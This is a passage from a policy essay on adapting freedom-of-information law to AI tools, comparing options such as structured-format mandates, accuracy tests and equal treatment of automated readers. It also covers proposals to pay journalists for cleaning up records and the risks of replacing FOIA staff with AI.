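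The rule could reduce public access to the ledger. If transcribing and checking the old handwriting takes ten minutes a page, the 600 pages would take 100 hours, or $3,000 at $30 an hour. A small town might well take the scans offline instead, as some towns have done with inaccessible PDFs. An exemption for old records would prevent that, but the rule would then no longer cover the ledger.

Whether the inspection site passes a legal test of access through AI tools depends on how the test is drafted. The site passes if the tester gives the tool a file, but fails if the tool has to fetch the file itself.

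Accuracy tests are much more useful to a records office than to a court. Staff can use them to find which table to fix, and a wrong result wastes an hour of work rather than causing a lawsuit.

### No worse treatment without a reason

Under the remaining option, an agency could not treat an automated reader worse than a person without a reason, such as protecting a server or someone's privacy. The ledger and the budget PDF would be lawful, because the city gives everyone the same poor files. The city would have to change the inspection site's restrictions or justify them. It could probably defend a human test during a traffic surge and a permanent limit on requests per minute, but not a permanent block on a page that puts almost no load on the server.

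If the law counted access through AI tools, agencies would need more server capacity and have more paperwork. Vendors supplied the firewall rules for many government sites, so someone would first have to find out what those rules block. A short list in the law of accepted reasons for blocking would save small offices most of that effort.

The European Commission's proposal on very large companies points partly the other way. The current directive requires non-discriminatory terms for reuse. COMMUNIA's *The Digital Omnibus and Open Data* (2025) explains that public bodies could charge very large enterprises even where supplying the data cost nothing extra, and could include a reasonable return on investment. COMMUNIA (2026), which campaigns for open access, also objects that bodies could set licence conditions for particular firms. These firms include the "gatekeepers" designated under EU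 competition rules, among them Google's parent company. In principle, a resident's access could then depend on whether she used Gemini or a smaller company's chatbot.

Open Future's *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus* (2025) accepts the proposal's higher charges, because the largest firms gain most from free public data. It opposes the special licences, because charges already address that imbalance and differing conditions would make datasets hard to combine. Members of the European Parliament tabled amendments to the article on special licences over the summer, according to the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026).

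A law on equal treatment would have to settle whether a company's size justifies treating it differently. Size can justify charging a company more to copy a whole archive, but it is a poor reason to refuse one page to a person who asks about it through the company's AI tool.

| Option | 1931 ledger | Excel budget posted as a PDF | Inspection site that blocks bots | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
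| Leave the law alone | Stays a scan | A requester may get the workbook, after a wait | Stays blocked unless a constitutional claim succeeds | Readers and people who sue |
| Structured formats for listed records | Off the list, so stays a scan | City must post the data | Open only if the rule covers the download too | Agencies, mostly once |
| Common tools must read it accurately | Probably fails, so the city transcribes or removes it | Depends on the tools and the pass mark | Depends on whether tools must fetch the file | Agencies, at every test |
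| No worse treatment without a reason | Lawful | Lawful | City must justify the block or lift it | Agencies, in server capacity |

The second and fourth options complement each other because one fixes the budget and the other the inspection site. Both cost much less than a general accuracy rule, but neither helps anyone read the ledger.

### Paying the people who clean up records

Journalists already turn some messy government records into usable data. In a 2026 law review article, Frank LoMonte, a lawyer for CNN and former director of the Brechner Center for Freedom of Information, proposed that governments pay them for it. He calls the scheme *net metering*, after the rules that let households with solar panels sell power back to the grid. A news organisation would earn the same hourly rate that the agency charges for producing records. In return, it would have to post the records online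 for free.

Suppose the city charges a newspaper $500 for ten hours spent finding and copying the ledger, and a reporter then spends 40 hours turning it into a spreadsheet. If the city had to pay for the reporter's time at the same $50 an hour, it would owe the newspaper $2,000, or $1,500 after subtracting its own bill. The city would then have a reason to supply tidier records next time and to keep its hourly rate low, which matters because high fees keep many people from obtaining records at all.

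LoMonte has evidence that the work is worth paying for. The FBI once acknowledged that two newspapers' data on police shootings were more reliable than its own.

Bell (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FOIA and Data-Driven Journalism*, raises several problems. The agency would have no say in which work it paid for, even if it had decided that a particular database wasn't worth the cost. Giving it a say would be worse, since officials could then reward friendly coverage, and the Free Speech Clause would almost certainly forbid such choices. The money might also come out of the budget for answering requests. That could mean longer waits for people in immigration proceedings, who need their own files to make their case and often wait a long time already.

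Bell also finds the limits arbitrary. LoMonte would pay only the news media, and perhaps only nonprofit outlets, partly because their finances are so bad. That would exclude Syracuse University's Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, which does the same kind of work with federal data. LoMonte argues that the programme would be affordable because the press makes few requests, but reliable payment would probably lead to more.

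If an AI model transcribes the ledger in ten minutes and the reporter spends 20 hours checking it, the checking is the valuable part, but the city can't verify that it happened. Paying by the hour would also reward a slow newsroom over an efficient one. Paying a fixed price per checked page and auditing a sample would avoid these problems, though the city would need someone to run the audit.

Bell suggests that giving governments more money to put their own records in usable form might do more good, and LoMonte also favours such spending. This is clearly right for a budget or an inspection log, because the city has the original data. Net metering makes more sense for records like the ledger, whose contents matter more to someone outside than to the office that stores them.

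### A right to information instead of records

A second proposal by LoMonte, in *Data Deserts and the Duty to Document*, would require agencies to create the datasets that the public needs to oversee them. He points out that freedom-of-information laws give people documents, so people get nothing if an agency never wrote the information down. There are no reliable national figures, for example, for deaths in county jails or crashes of postal trucks. He would extend the existing duty to search diligently for records to cover records that an agency was reckless in failing to create.

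Existing law may offer partial precedents. New Jersey requires police to release certain information about a crime within 24 hours of a request, and a state court observed in 2015 that an oral announcement might be enough. The governor's order behind that rule adds that police need not obtain information they don't have. India's law directs public bodies to publish information regularly so that people seldom have to ask for it, and a 2025 Mexican law requires agencies to document every act that arises from their powers.

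LoMonte concedes that recording every conversation would be burdensome and probably counterproductive. Earlier duties to compile data, such as those on campus crime, have produced only modest results because enforcement was weak. Mexico dissolved its independent transparency regulator shortly before it passed its new law. U.S. courts have also been unhelpful. When a watchdog group sued the Department of Homeland Security for failing to keep track of children it had separated from their parents, a judge dismissed the first complaint as too broad, and the group refiled and lost on the merits.

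LoMonte's argument is about missing data and does not involve AI tools. But even the modest New Jersey version would change the dispute over format. If the city owes a resident the information it holds, it has to tell her what a 1931 ledger entry records. A clerk can do that by reading one page, without transcribing the other 599. A chatbot that passes on her question is then only a way to submit it.

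A right to information would also require records offices to answer general questions, so the requests for opening hours that annoyed Pennsylvania officials would be legitimate. Answers are harder to check than documents, and an official can leave out embarrassing details. A right to information is therefore safe only as an addition to the right to the record.

### When AI replaces the staff

Any of these duties would tempt a short-staffed agency to automate the work. One vendor told Government Executive (2026) that governments can either charge the community for requests or find tools that meet the demand without hiring more people. Michael Reitz, in *Artificial intelligence and the new era of government transparency*, wants to go further and let the public get records "without the government playing gatekeeper". He argues that with guardrails in the code and continual updates, AI could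 become the safest way to release records, as well as the fastest and cheapest.

Baron and Wilczek make the more careful case that, at the current pace of review, refusing to use AI also keeps records from the public. The National Archives holds 634 million White House emails and has opened less than 1% of them, mainly because archivists look for personal information by hand. Under its current rules, emails from George W. Bush's presidency that contain such information will not be fully open until 2084. Federal FOIA staff seem to agree with them, since those in the committee's focus groups wanted AI-assisted redaction.

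In *AI and FOIA*, Howard accepts that such tools can help, but calls it a "historic mistake" to gut FOIA offices and hope generative AI makes up the difference. He wrote after the federal government had dismissed FOIA officials and many of the technologists who could have helped them. He argues that agencies should hire more people and pair them with technologists, and that they shouldn't use an inaccurate tool and then claim to have searched properly.

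Howard's most practical point is that AI depends on accurate, well-organised data, which agencies neglected to produce under the OPEN Government Data Act. An agency that left its records as scans now has to run its own search and redaction tools on them, and it gets the same errors that residents do. Reitz's plan is even riskier, because a name released by mistake can't be taken back.

The committee recommended that Congress direct agencies to fund FOIA work at a level that lets them answer requests on time. If a legislature required agencies to publish structured data, some of the same staff would have to check it. Without added funding, agencies could meet that requirement only by delaying other people's requests.
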